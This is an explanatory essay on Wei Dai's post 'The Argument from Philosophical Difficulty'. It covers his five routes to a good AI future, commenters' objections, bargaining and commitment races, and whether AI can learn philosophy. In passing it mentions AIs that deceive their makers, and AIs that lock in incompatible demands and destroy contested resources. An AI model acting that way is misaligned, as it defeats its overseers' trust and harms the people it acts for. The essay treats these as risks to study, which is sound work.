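# Wei Dai's "The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty"

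## What the post argues

Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* is a post of a few hundred words about advanced AI and the long-term future. It appeared on 10 February 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion site that carries much of the informal writing on AI risk, and on its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Dai argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, that humans find these questions hard, and that every way he knows of coping with this could easily go wrong. This is one of several arguments for working on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing great harm. Unlike many of the others, it would still apply if engineers built an AI that did what they wanted.

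Dai is a computer engineer who released the cryptographic library Crypto++ in 1995. In 1998 he proposed b-money, a digital currency that the bitcoin white paper later cited. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he introduced updateless decision theory in August 2009. Under this theory, an agent follows the plan it would have picked before learning its situation. Dai has continued to write about AI safety and philosophy on LessWrong.

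The post is short partly because it began as a comment on Richard Ngo's (2019) *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, published on 21 January. Ngo examined why people at a recent conference thought AI safety mattered, and counted at least six arguments, any one of which a person could believe while rejecting the rest. His list covers AIs that maximise the wrong goal, the difficulty of giving an AI any chosen goal, competition that hands the economy to AIs with the wrong values, the danger of trusting any human with absolute power, misuse and accidents, and the size of AI's likely effects. Ngo credited Dai with drawing attention to the danger of absolute power. The list did not include philosophical difficulty, which Dai put forward in a comment on 23 January as an argument he had "been pushing since the early days" without much success. He then reposted the comment so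 that people could refer to it.

### The five routes

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which Dai posted the same day, counts a question as philosophical when it confuses people and they have no established method for answering it. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true independently of what people think, includes many such questions. So does decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. Metaphilosophy is the study of philosophical reasoning itself. By "solving" metaphilosophy, Dai means understanding that reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning. Mathematicians can write down the rules of proof so exactly that a computer can check every step, but nobody can yet do this for an argument in ethics.

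Dai lists five scenarios in which philosophical difficulty does not spoil the outcome:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems ahead of time and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy and program that in, and the AI then solves philosophical problems on its own.
3. People build an AI that learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or that uses simulated humans to do the philosophy.
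4. Humanity agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before it settles space. It then spends thousands or millions of years on the questions, perhaps with help from AIs. This is the "long reflection".
5. Developers make AIs corrigible to their users, which means that the AIs accept correction and keep helping those users to stay in control. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a "fair share" of the universe until they find the answers.

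For the future as a whole to turn out mostly good by route 5, AIs must be corrigible, enough users must care about philosophy, and ignorance must not cause a disaster while those users are still working on philosophical problems.

Dai had already set out routes 1 to 3 on 17 July 2013 in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, where he criticised the plan of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, to build a "Friendly AI". He took this to mean an AI that would take charge of the universe and waste as little of its potential value as possible. Route 1 was "normative AI". Route 2 was "white-box metaphilosophical AI", whose builders understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm. Route 3 was "black-box metaphilosophical AI", whose builders rely on the minds of human philosophers without knowing what those minds are doing.

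Dai worried that normative AI requires its builders to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe, even though human philosophers have made slow progress on some of the known ones over decades or centuries. He thought black-box AI would be hard to test because people cannot easily debug what they do not understand. Some black-box designs would also need superhuman power before they could start on the philosophy, and he saw no reason to trust such an AI in the meantime. He thought white-box AI was perhaps the most promising approach, but he saw no progress on it and no clear hint of how to begin.

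The 2013 post also mentions two possibilities that Dai left off the later list. One is that any superintelligence might turn to philosophy on its own, though he saw no way to be confident of this in advance. The other, which he favoured, is making humans considerably smarter before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Dai wrote that routes 4 and 5, which other people came up with, made him slightly more optimistic. He thought he had taken the idea of the long reflection from an interview that the philosopher William MacAskill gave to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, but was not sure who had suggested it first. He thought it fairly likely that humanity will need at least a hundred years of reflection, though not necessarily millions, and he saw little strategic difference between the two.

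### The argument in steps

Dai wrote the argument as continuous prose. It comes apart into three premises and a conclusion:

1. A good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard.
2. The known ways of getting those answers, or of coming to no harm while they are missing, are the five routes.
3. Human safety problems, competitive pressure and poor coordination make it hard to complete any of the routes without something going wrong.
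4. So the target that people have to hit with AI is smaller than it would otherwise appear.

Dai uses "human safety problems" to mean failures of human judgment and values that resemble known failures of machine-learning systems. He does not say which threats affect which routes, but some pairings are easy to make. A company that waits for philosophers to finish their work, as route 1 requires, may lose to one that does not, and the same is true of route 2. A long reflection requires everyone capable of settling space to hold off for a century or more. Routes 3 and 5 rely on human judgment, which the AI either copies or serves, so any flaws in that judgment carry over.

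The whole argument is conditional. Dai introduces the routes in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* with the words "assuming everything else goes well with the AI", setting aside AIs that deceive their makers, pursue the wrong goal or break down. Those dangers, if real, add to this one, and solving them would not remove it. The conclusion is also comparative. Dai gives no probability of a bad outcome, and someone who already thought the target was tiny, or enormous, could accept premises 1 to 3 and change their view only a little.

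The bad outcome Dai mainly has in mind is a future in which humanity survives but the right values, whatever those turn out to be, control only a small part of the universe. In a later discussion under Ngo's post *AGIs as collectives* (2020), he wrote that this worries him more than extinction. People could live through such a future without noticing that anything had gone wrong.

Dai does not list the hard questions in the post, so the first premise depends on his other writing. Readers also need that writing to determine how exact the answers must be.

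### Whether the routes fail together

Premise 3 is about each route separately, but the conclusion is about all of them together, so the inference is less safe than it looks. Dai gives no numbers, but suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five routes has a 15% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. If a single cause makes all five succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 15%.

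The cases in between can be modeled with a shared obstacle, such as a world too divided to coordinate on anything, that blocks every route if it is present. If it is absent, the routes succeed independently, at whatever rate keeps each route's overall chance of success at 15%.

| Chance of the shared obstacle | Chance of each route if the obstacle is absent | Chance that at least one route works |
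|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 56% |
| 50% | 30% | 42% |
| 80% | 75% | 20% |
| 85% | 100% | 15% |

A shared obstacle with a 50% chance of occurring lowers the total only from 56% to 42%. The total falls to near 15% only if the shared obstacle accounts for nearly all of the failures. The argument therefore needs the same few causes to be at work in most of the five difficulties.

Dai's wording suggests that he thinks the routes share causes of failure, since he names one set of threats for the whole list. In the comments he pointed out that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so human slowness at philosophy could be another shared cause, at least for routes 1 and 2. But he also gave a reason to think the failures are not all shared. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked whether Dai's doubts about corrigible AI counted equally against routes 1 to 3. Dai thought they did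 not, because an AI that understood philosophical reasoning or consulted idealised humans could repair damage to its user's values after the fact, while a merely corrigible AI could not. If he is right, one of the main threats to route 5 is much less serious for routes 2 and 3.

One route may also lead to another. Shah suggested that a person and a corrigible AI could work on metaphilosophy together, which would make route 5 partly a way of reaching route 2. Together, these points put the invented case somewhere between 15% and 56%, and the post gives no basis for narrowing that range.

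### Missing routes

The first complaint was about the second premise. A commenter called Shmi wrote that any claim of the form "there are only N ways that X is possible", outside a mathematical proof, looked like "another argument from lack of imagination". Dai replied that he hadn't claimed this. He had listed the ways that he and then other people had thought of, and in a later post had asked what else might be possible. He also asked Shmi: if people work on a problem for some time and every plausible approach they find looks difficult, isn't that useful evidence that the problem is difficult?

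Shmi agreed that it was, and apologised for perhaps having misread him as nearly certain. Shmi added that it counts most when the people who are stuck have already solved related problems, as physicists had when they turned to a quantum theory of gravity in the 1950s and 60s and made very little progress. Shmi's counterexample was quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, where calculations run into the "Landau pole", an energy at which the interaction becomes infinitely strong. Shmi said Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years because of this. The theory later became the most precise in physics, although the inconsistency remains. Shmi suspected that work on AI could likewise go well enough without anyone solving all the philosophical problems, and thought route 5 hinted at this.

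Dai's reply is sound as far as it goes, but the strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search has been. In 2013 he wrote that there was no strong evidence that metaphilosophy is superhumanly hard, because so few people had tried. That falls well short of Shmi's condition. The list of routes has also grown, from three to five in under six years. But a new route helps only if it can succeed where the others fail. With the invented figures above, a sixth independent route would raise the total from 56% to 62%, while a sixth route subject to the same decisive cause would add nothing. A good case for shared causes would therefore also largely answer Shmi.

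### Too little scrutiny

In May 2020 Ngo made a more general objection, which did not mention philosophical difficulty by name, in the comments on his post *AGIs as collectives* (originally "AGIs as populations"). Dai had listed about thirty arguments for AI risk and called them highly disjunctive, meaning that only one has to be right. Ngo answered that almost all arguments are bad, especially arguments about the future, which require new concepts. He thought credence in an argument should follow something like an S-shaped curve, staying close to zero until people have put real work into examining its assumptions and the ways it might fail, and only then starting to climb. He said that most of the arguments on Dai's list had not been critically examined in even one blog post, and he suspected that they seemed credible by association with the few that had.

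He used "metaphilosophy" as an example of a concept that seems to refer to something but carries hidden assumptions. He suggested that someone living a thousand years ago might have said just as confidently that progress in "metatheology" was the most important thing.

Dai thought the dispute came down to priors and who bears the burden of proof. His own prior was that making something smarter than humans is dangerous unless people know exactly what they are doing, including socially and politically. Ngo put the burden on whoever proposes a way for the world to end. Dai answered that civilisation's capacity to damage itself has grown with its power, through two world wars and the invention of nuclear weapons, so he was only extending a trend. He compared Ngo to someone before the nuclear age who took seriously only the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because nobody had worked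 out the other dangers in enough detail. He also pointed to his earlier posts, though he admitted that he seldom lays out every step or answers every objection, and offered to amend them if Ngo would say where they failed to convince. Ngo doubted that amending them would help, since the arguments' basic concepts might be wrong.

Both positions have a weakness. On Ngo's curve, an argument that nobody examines stays near zero however good it is, so a low score may reflect neglect. Dai's prior supports caution about superhuman AI in general, but it gives no special support to the claim that philosophy is where things will go wrong. A reader could share the prior and think all of the danger lies elsewhere. The claim about philosophy therefore has to rest on details, and the post gives few. Its opening premise refers to "a lot of philosophical questions" without naming any.

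## Which philosophical questions matter, and how well they must be answered

In 2019 Dai, in *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, listed questions that had come up in his own thinking about AI. He suspected that philosophers stayed away from AI safety partly because they did not know the questions were there. In plainer words, they include:

- How should an agent choose when other agents can predict its choices or read its source code?
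- Does a universe that can support more computation matter more than one that can support less?
- What would be a fair way to share the benefits of AI, and do people in other times and places have a claim on them?
- How should an AI combine the wishes of several users, and how should two AIs that want to merge combine theirs?
- What makes a claim about what someone ought to do correct?
- What counts as good philosophical reasoning, and will things go well if people decide how to use their share of the benefits by their own reasoning?

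In November 2025 Dai published a longer list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. To "legibilize" a problem is to make it clear to the people who decide what happens with AI. The list adds the foundations of probability theory and bargaining between agents who are unsure about logical or mathematical facts.

Some of these questions matter only under certain plans. In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai gave decision theory as an example of a problem specific to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's approach. Many philosophical mistakes are also harmless, because a wrong answer damages the long-term future only if someone acts on it with a large part of the available resources and cannot easily reverse the decision. Wrong answers to some questions in metaethics and decision theory could do such damage.

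### Would everyone's values converge?

One open question in metaethics is whether people who reasoned well for long enough would end up with the same values. Someone who thinks moral claims can be true whatever anyone believes has more reason to expect this than someone who thinks values are only attitudes. Dai wrote in the comments on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* that if everyone ultimately should converge on the same values, "all of our current conflicts are really mistakes", and that nobody can be sure either way in the foreseeable future.

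Suppose a world government has to divide up space and assumes that values never converge. It gives everyone an equal share and an AI that will permanently carry out that person's present wishes. If values would in fact have converged, this seemingly fair division locks most people into a mistake. Nobody complains, because the AIs are following instructions, even as they use the shares for things their owners would have rejected after more thought.

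Suppose the government assumes the opposite. It builds a single AI to work out the values everyone would agree on and act on them everywhere. If there are no such values, the result depends on whose opinions the AI started from and how its builders set up the procedure. Everyone else then lives in a universe that serves preferences they don't share, and the AI treats their objections as errors.

Even a policy that sounds modest could cause very large losses. One commenter on the 2025 list suggested preventing waste by requiring that humans, or other minds able to govern themselves, live in distant colonies. Another replied that if only welfare counts, the best use of resources is probably either a small number of minds much "larger" than human ones or a huge number of much smaller ones, since it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were best. The second commenter thought that things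 other than welfare matter too, so this is not a case for replacing people. But if only welfare counts, the proposed requirement would lose most of what the colonies could have achieved.

People could act without knowing the truth about metaethics if they found a plan that doesn't depend on it. In his 2019 list, Dai asks for AI designs that make few metaethical assumptions, or that are likely to turn out well whichever metaethical theory is true. *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* similarly recommends explaining why a safety plan would lead to a good or acceptable outcome under each plausible position that people now hold. In the example, the government could hand out temporary shares and forbid permanent instructions. So the first premise is too strong if it means that people must know the truth about metaethics before they act. But checking that a plan doesn't depend on that truth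 also takes philosophical skill.

### Bargaining with agents who can predict each other

The ultimatum game shows why decision theory could matter. One player proposes a split of $10, and the other accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Under causal decision theory, one of the standard theories, an agent picks the act with the best physical consequences. Such an agent will accept an offer of one cent, because refusing would leave it with nothing. A proposer who can predict this will offer one cent.

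The causal agent does no better as proposer if it knows the responder will refuse anything below $9.99. It offers $9.99 and keeps the remaining cent. An AI that bargained this way for humanity could lose nearly all the gains from every deal with a tougher AI.

The obvious fix is to commit in advance to refusing bad offers, but if both sides commit to taking no less than $9.99, their demands add up to $19.98 and there is no deal. *The Commitment Races problem* describes how agents could end up in this position. An agent that simply weighs consequences will give in to any commitment it has already learned about. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before it finds out what the other has done, and so before it has thought very hard. Even studying a rival can be a mistake, since a rival who knows it is being studied has a reason to commit to a harsh demand.

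Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, worry about powerful AIs doing this in practice. An AI might make its commitments credible by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can inspect. That could help, because each side could promise to cooperate if and only if the other made the same promise. It could also let both sides lock in incompatible demands. If both demand the same galaxies, the loss is whatever they destroy in fighting over them or leave unused.

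There are two fairly good replies. One is that the first powerful AI might prevent any rival from arising, and so have nobody nearby to bargain with. The other is that an AI with a poor decision theory might notice the flaw and fix it. The second reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent judges its repairs by the theory it already has. An agent that follows causal decision theory sees no benefit in changing how it responds to predictions that others have already made, so it may build a successor that those others can still exploit. Whether AI can be trusted to do better depends on its general philosophical ability.

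Dai is not optimistic that humans will settle the matter first. In the comments on *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), he pointed out that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and that such a definition could itself be flawed. Researchers can search for years and still not rule out a flaw they have missed. Yet he thought decision theory more tractable than some other philosophical questions, such as how to tell whether a physical system is having a positive or negative experience. He reasoned that a good decision theory has to solve many problems at once, which makes progress easier to recognise, though he admitted that the lack of clear progress in recent years could count against this.

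### The creatures in the game

Dai once used a thought experiment about such a system to answer a commenter who trusted gut instincts more than reflection. The commenter's example was a grand theory of society on which killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age. People's gut instinct is to reject this theory, and they are right. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but he thought instincts are reliable only in situations like the ones that formed them.

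He asked the commenter to imagine playing a game on a very powerful future computer and discovering that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. He then asked whether it would be all right to shut the game down.

Perhaps it is if the player saves the game first. If the player later resumes it, the creatures will not notice a gap. But the saved file is the same whether or not the player ever plans to resume the game, so the player has to decide whether the file has value of its own or is only useful for continuing the creatures' lives. Dai then supposed that the player cannot save the game but can recreate the creatures from a pseudorandom seed, the number from which the program generates everything else. The seed, like the file, lets the player bring the creatures back, though it is strange to think that writing down a number can keep a population from dying.

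Copies make it harder to judge whether shutting down the game is bad. Suppose the same creatures appear in every run, and other copies of the game are running elsewhere in the galaxy, some of them forever. Shutting down one copy does no harm if all that matters is that these lives continue somewhere, but if the experiences in each copy count separately, it is as bad as shutting down the only copy. Dai also asked about two identical copies on the same computer, where shutting one down destroys either half of the value or none.

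A civilisation that can run minds on computers would face the same question, with more at stake than for one player. If it runs a million identical copies of one excellent life, it has created either a million good lives or just one. No experiment would show which, because every copy behaves the same way on both views.

Dai objected that refusing to shut the game down could waste a lot of resources that could have created more value elsewhere, if shutting it down is in fact fine. Refusing would also prolong any suffering the creatures might be experiencing. These are convincing reasons not to adopt a permanent rule against shutdown, since a civilisation that never switched off anything possibly sentient would have its computers filled by whatever happened to evolve first. But they are much weaker reasons not to wait a week. If the creatures' lives seem tolerable, a short delay does little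 harm, and a wrong shutdown may be impossible to undo.

### A pretty good future

These examples all show that a wrong answer could lose value, but not that the future would be bad. William_S raised this point in a comment on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He suggested that it might be fairly easy to solve philosophical problems well enough to get a "pretty good" future and avoid bad ones, but very hard or impossible to solve them well enough to get an optimal one. Dai seemed to assume that even a pretty good future would be hard to achieve, and William_S asked why.

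Dai referred him to two earlier posts. One, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, from June 2018, builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom argued that with very advanced technology, the reachable universe could support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay in settling it means losing a huge number of them. Dai asked whether even more might be at stake.

Dai considered the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a universe. If that is true, some universes have far more computing power than ours, and computers in some of them are probably simulating ours. People here might be able to escape such a simulation, or affect the world outside it, by exploiting a bug in the computer or a psychological weakness in whoever runs it. The simulators might also let them out of kindness or for company. Influence might not require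 a simulation, since a superintelligence elsewhere could work out what people here would decide and act on it. Dai imagined that a superintelligence descended from humanity would first determine whether any of this was a good idea. If so, it would spend part of this universe's resources looking for richer universes and working out how best to influence them.

The potential gain is so large that it can outweigh everything else, at least for a total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of all lives. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of success is one in a million and a richer universe could support a trillion times as many good lives as ours. The expected gain is then a million times the number of good lives our universe could support. A civilisation could miss this gain by never thinking of the possibility, by getting the expected value wrong, by misjudging the value of another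 universe's strange inhabitants, or by choosing the wrong way to exert influence. Dai noted that empirical feedback on these questions seems impossible.

This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an absurdly large reward for a small payment, and paying has the higher expected value on a naive calculation. Dai was not sure the comparison fails. He replied that he was not asking anyone to "pay the mugger" yet, only to get into a position to find out the right thing to do.

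William_S had been thinking of something less ambitious, such as human-descended beings living happy lives in this universe. Dai conceded that there was "a significant chance that we could just get lucky", since influencing richer universes might turn out to be impossible or not worthwhile, in which case people would lose nothing by never solving that problem. But he did not think that anyone trying to minimise existential risk should rely on this. William_S then accepted that more work on philosophy was worthwhile because people risk losing large amounts of value, but not that efforts to reach a pretty good future were doomed without a lot of philosophical progress. The exchange ended after Dai asked about the other post he had cited, which concerns AIs and the safety of the people who use them.

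These arguments support William_S's version. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* gives little reason to think that a pretty good future is hard to reach, because it measures losses against a far better one. How much those losses matter is also a philosophical question. For a total utilitarian, a happy future confined to this universe could be a tiny fraction of what was possible, but for someone who thinks each additional happy life adds less value than the one before, it could be close to the best available.

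### Ordinary decency, and survival first

A commenter made a tougher version of the objection in 2023 in reply to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, where Dai had asked why almost nobody else was working on the subject. The commenter, who was then building a company, argued that humanity would soon be dead without rapid progress on urgent practical problems such as regulation and AI safety. They thought metaphilosophy was important and that the best futures might eventually require it, but considered it less urgent than avoiding extinction in the next five years. They added that buying time would help philosophy as well.

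Dai answered that "everyone dying isn't the worst thing that could happen". Selfishly, he was a bit more scared of surviving into a dystopia run by a superintelligence aligned in some narrow technical sense. He was less sure from an impartial point of view, but thought it at least plausible that building an aligned AI without making the resulting civilisation safe would not be good.

The commenter thought that futures of extreme suffering were very unlikely, and that the way to avoid them was "bog standard decent humanist deontological values" rather than metaphilosophy. Deontological values are rules about how to treat people, such as not killing or torturing them. The commenter thought that much of the danger came from the utilitarian urge to maximise the good, and that people who aim for "good enough" avoid most of it.

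The point about urgency concerns what to do first, and is compatible with everything in Dai's first premise. The point about decency does challenge that premise. Modest goals would rule out many disasters, including the golden age that begins with a massacre, and two AIs that each wanted only a reasonable share would be less likely to make impossible demands. But ordinary rules are hard to apply in cases like the game. "Do not kill" is clear enough when applied to people, but much less clear when applied to a saved file or the second of two identical copies. Ordinary values are therefore good enough as long as the future stays fairly ordinary or people can agree not to create the strange cases.

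In 2025 a commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* proposed testing each problem by trying to tell a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe even though the AI is corrigible and aligned in the ordinary sense. The longer people fail to find such a story, the commenter argued, the more likely it is that the problem can safely go unsolved. The commenter put *Beyond Astronomical Waste* among the "super-esoteric" problems that can wait until after aligned AI. The test is useful for disasters, and there is a fairly clear story for conflicting commitments, but it works badly for missed opportunities. A civilisation that fails to influence a richer universe would look just like one that never had the chance, so there is no catastrophe to describe.

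### Leaving the answers open

A commenter called avturchin suggested under the 2019 post that, if good answers are not available, people could avoid acting irreversibly on any answer. Nobody would fill the universe with "orgasmatronium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, based on one theory. Different groups would try different answers locally and change their minds over time, as a person goes through several philosophies in one life. The commenter admitted that this "obviously creates astronomical opportunity costs", but thought it would prevent astronomical mistakes.

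Dai has come to a similar view, arguing in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that people are still very far from knowing what rationality and morality consist of, and that the most important thing for now is to build up and preserve "normative option value". How much people lose by waiting depends on how long they wait. If the resources of the reachable universe drained away steadily over ten billion years, a century's delay would waste only a hundred-millionth of them. Bostrom also concluded that utilitarians should care more about making eventual space settlement likely than about making it fast. But waiting forever would waste everything that irreversible action could have achieved, and avturchin did not say how people would know when to stop waiting.

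Some choices can't be reversed, even if people want them to be. Ending a local experiment doesn't undo the suffering that happened during it, and a rival AI's commitment stays in force even while everyone else is undecided.

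## Whether AI can be made good at philosophy

Waiting helps only if somebody eventually finds the answers. Routes 1 to 3 are ways of finding them: solve the problems in advance, solve metaphilosophy, or have the AI learn from humans. Dai explains in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* why he finds all three hard. Much of the later dispute is about whether AI developers will overcome these difficulties in the ordinary course of their work.

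### A method with no finishing line

Dai starts from the observation that people sometimes handle unfamiliar situations better than machine-learning systems do. When a situation differs from its training data, which researchers call a distributional shift, a trained system extrapolates more or less at random. A person can notice that the case is strange and feel confused. For example, someone who has only thought about duties to people may, when asked whether insects matter morally, stop and reason instead of applying an old rule.

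Dai thinks this kind of reasoning may work on any problem, but it is very slow. In mathematics, a proof settles the dispute, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws. In philosophy, any argument may have a counterargument, which may have its own counterargument, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds is enough for every question.

Dai describes this with an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints its answer and stops. Schmidhuber's general Turing machine can change what it has printed, and it may run forever. It solves a problem if, after a finite number of changes, its output is correct and never changes again.

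No ordinary program can work out, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop. A general Turing machine always ends up with the right answer, because it can print "runs forever", start running the program, and change its answer to "stops" if the program stops. But someone who reads "runs forever" after a billion steps can't tell whether that answer is final.

The definition of knowledge has a similar history. For some 2,300 years, as a commenter on Dai's post noted, philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. In a similar case, someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Their belief is true and justified, but few people would call it knowledge.

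Some philosophers repaired the definition by adding that the belief must not rest on a false assumption, such as that the clock is running. Others then described a driver who sees a real barn in a district where, unknown to him, most "barns" are painted fronts. He correctly identifies the barn just by looking, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. One response is to require that the belief come from a method that is reliable in those surroundings. In Dai's comparison, each of these answers is an edit to the machine's output, and nobody could tell whether the latest edit is the last.

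This makes route 1 look bad, because people who wanted to program in the answers would not know when they had them. But the comparison assumes that human philosophy will eventually settle on the right answers. A general Turing machine that solves a problem does this by definition, whereas philosophy might keep changing forever or settle on a mistake.

The commenter who defended ordinary decency under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought it plausible that people make philosophy up from their assumptions and surroundings, and that no way of doing it is correct, just as no preferences are. Dai said he had entertained this idea and wished more people would study it. Another commenter pointed out that it could make the work more urgent, because AIs cannot discover a correct method if none exists, so people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing philosophy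 over to AIs. The first commenter thought this was not unreasonable.

### Understanding the method or copying it

Route 2 is to find out how philosophy works, just as someone who had a single general Turing machine, and no other way to solve some very important problems, would try to find out how the machine worked. Dai sees a precedent in the philosophy of science and in logic, where philosophers stopped tackling scientific and mathematical questions one by one and worked out methods for answering them. Metaphilosophy would work out methods for answering philosophical questions.

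One commenter doubted that moving up a level makes the problem easier, since nobody would expect much "meta-mathematics" from a person who cannot understand mathematics. Another noted that automating a skill tends to be harder than having it, just as programming a robot to walk is harder than walking. This commenter expected a general method to emerge only after philosophers had solved many particular problems and noticed what the solutions had in common.

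Dai replied that people can already do philosophy, though slowly, and that a class of problems can be easier to understand than a single problem within it. For example, a programmer who gives an AI a good decision theory does not need to understand every decision it will face. Still, he said work on metaphilosophy had only a small chance of a high return. Elsewhere, Dai has estimated that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, based on the history of metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

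Route 3 avoids the need to understand the method by copying it. To show why this is also hard, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

- **Proposing** new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- **Evaluating** the ones already proposed.
- **Updating** a hidden state, in response to past arguments, that changes how a person does both of the other things.

A student who reads Gettier may drop a definition of knowledge, and may also become more inclined to look for odd cases and less trusting of neat definitions. Her later papers won't show this change directly, only some of its effects.

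Dai thought that machine learning might be able to evaluate philosophical arguments. Developers could train a model to rate arguments as people do, then search for the ones it rates highest. He thought the other two activities, producing new ideas and updating the hidden state, would be very hard or impossible to learn, because there are too few examples of new philosophical ideas to train on and nobody can observe the hidden state. He allowed that a search without them might work, but saw no reason to be confident that it would avoid disaster in the long run. Without updating, the model would keep applying the standards in its training data, however many new arguments it processed.

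The shortage of examples looks less serious than it did in 2019, since language models can now produce arguments and objections in any quantity. It is less clear whether they produce new ideas, even in mathematics. In a discussion under Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran mentioned claims that AI systems proving theorems are worse than people at generating reusable ideas. If so, they might use up the available conjectures without adding new ideas. He was not sure that the claims were accurate, or that they would still be true in a few months.

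William_S suggested a way to test models that copy human philosophical reasoning. Researchers would build better and better models, compare them with human reasoning kept out of the training data, and check whether each model rates the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous, even if its own answer differs. If the models still accepted one another's answers as they improved, people could act on an answer that most of them accepted.

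Dai thought it would be easy to miss an error that nobody knew to test for, since the models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that people had not yet noticed. He considered it much safer to put some of the best philosophers and AI researchers in a protected environment, free of time pressure, and let them decide when to delegate to other methods.

Developers could put William_S's idea into practice by training a model only on writing from before 1963 and asking it what knowledge is. If it found Gettier's counterexample, that would be strong evidence that it can propose new ideas. But the experiment works only because people already know the counterexample and accept it. Ten models trained on the same old texts might all say that knowledge is justified true belief, and their agreement would be little evidence that they were right.

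In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* Dai described how four people he knew, whom he did not name, saw the problem:

- Person A expected the first human-level AI to gain a big lead. If it was aligned, it could quickly "upload" human minds, meaning run them on computers, and leave the philosophy to them.
- Person B thought philosophical competence would not be very hard to ensure and had an idea that they were pretty sure would work, but was too busy to publish or discuss it.
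- Person C kept metaphilosophy at the back of their mind while working mostly on other parts of AI safety.
- Person D thought it important and neglected, but considered themselves better suited to making AIs try to do what people want.

Dai concluded that humanity was far from having the problem under control. Four private conversations are weak evidence about a whole field, and nobody can assess an unpublished idea. Person A's plan is the most interesting because it avoids the problem of the hidden state, which a faithful upload of a philosopher would include. But uploads need time to think, so the plan relies on one AI being far enough ahead that no rival forces a decision before they are ready.

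### Will technology pull further ahead?

Technology already advances faster than philosophy. Rohin Shah argued in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that the relevant question is whether AI would make the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. He expected AI to have strengths and weaknesses similar to those of humans, because developers would produce it in much the way that evolution produced humans. He added, with little confidence, that philosophy might even catch up somewhat with technology, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave more room for improvement, and because AI can learn from the many philosophical texts online.

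Dai replied that there is probably at least ten times as much scientific and engineering writing as philosophical writing. More importantly, experiments and real-world results show when a technological idea has failed. Even a few experiments make AI less likely to go "off the rails", so developers can push it much harder. He also expected companies to spend more on technical ability because customers would pay more for it.

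Shah accepted the point about ground truth for AI that works on such problems directly. He was less convinced by the point about money, because society already spends far more on technology than on philosophy and AI companies would only continue that pattern.

Their disagreement depends partly on how they measure the gap between technology and philosophy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that technology would advance 10 units per decade and philosophy 1 without AI. If AI makes both ten times faster, the gap grows by 90 units per decade instead of 9. But philosophy still advances 10 units by the time technology advances 100, the same as without AI, so people reach each new technology sooner but with no less philosophical progress. If AI makes technology ten times faster and philosophy only twice as fast, philosophy advances 2 units instead of 10 by the time technology advances 100.

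So a human-like profile would keep philosophy from falling further behind in the sense that matters most. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai offered image generators as a counterexample to such profiles. Stable Diffusion made beautiful landscapes but often drew people with four or six fingers, an imbalance that would be very odd in a human artist. Good pictures of hands make up a small part of the training data, and Dai thought the same was true of good philosophy. But anyone can spot a bad hand, photographers can take more pictures, and programmers can use knowledge of anatomy. Dai saw nothing comparable for philosophy.

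One commenter suspected that the landscapes were just as bad as the hands and that people didn't notice. That would make the analogy more worrying, since mistakes in philosophy may also go unnoticed.

Dai later added that image generators had become much better at drawing hands, while leading models still could not count fingers. Shown a picture with eight fingers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered ten, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve. This is slight evidence against Dai's earlier guess that evaluating would be easier for AI than proposing, because AI had learned to draw hands before it could count their fingers. However, those models are now old, and counting fingers is a different task from philosophy.

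James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026) gives a reason to expect uneven progress. It describes models that keep improving when given far more computing power for a task than they had for almost any task in training. Tillman thinks this improvement can probably continue for longer where small steps forward are easy to recognise, as in mathematics and computer security. This is close to Dai's point about ground truth. Tillman also thinks the gains will likely spread to other subjects as AIs learn to detect finer differences in quality. The essay does not measure philosophical ability.

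Dai also still considers the question open. In an interview for Forethought, he and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

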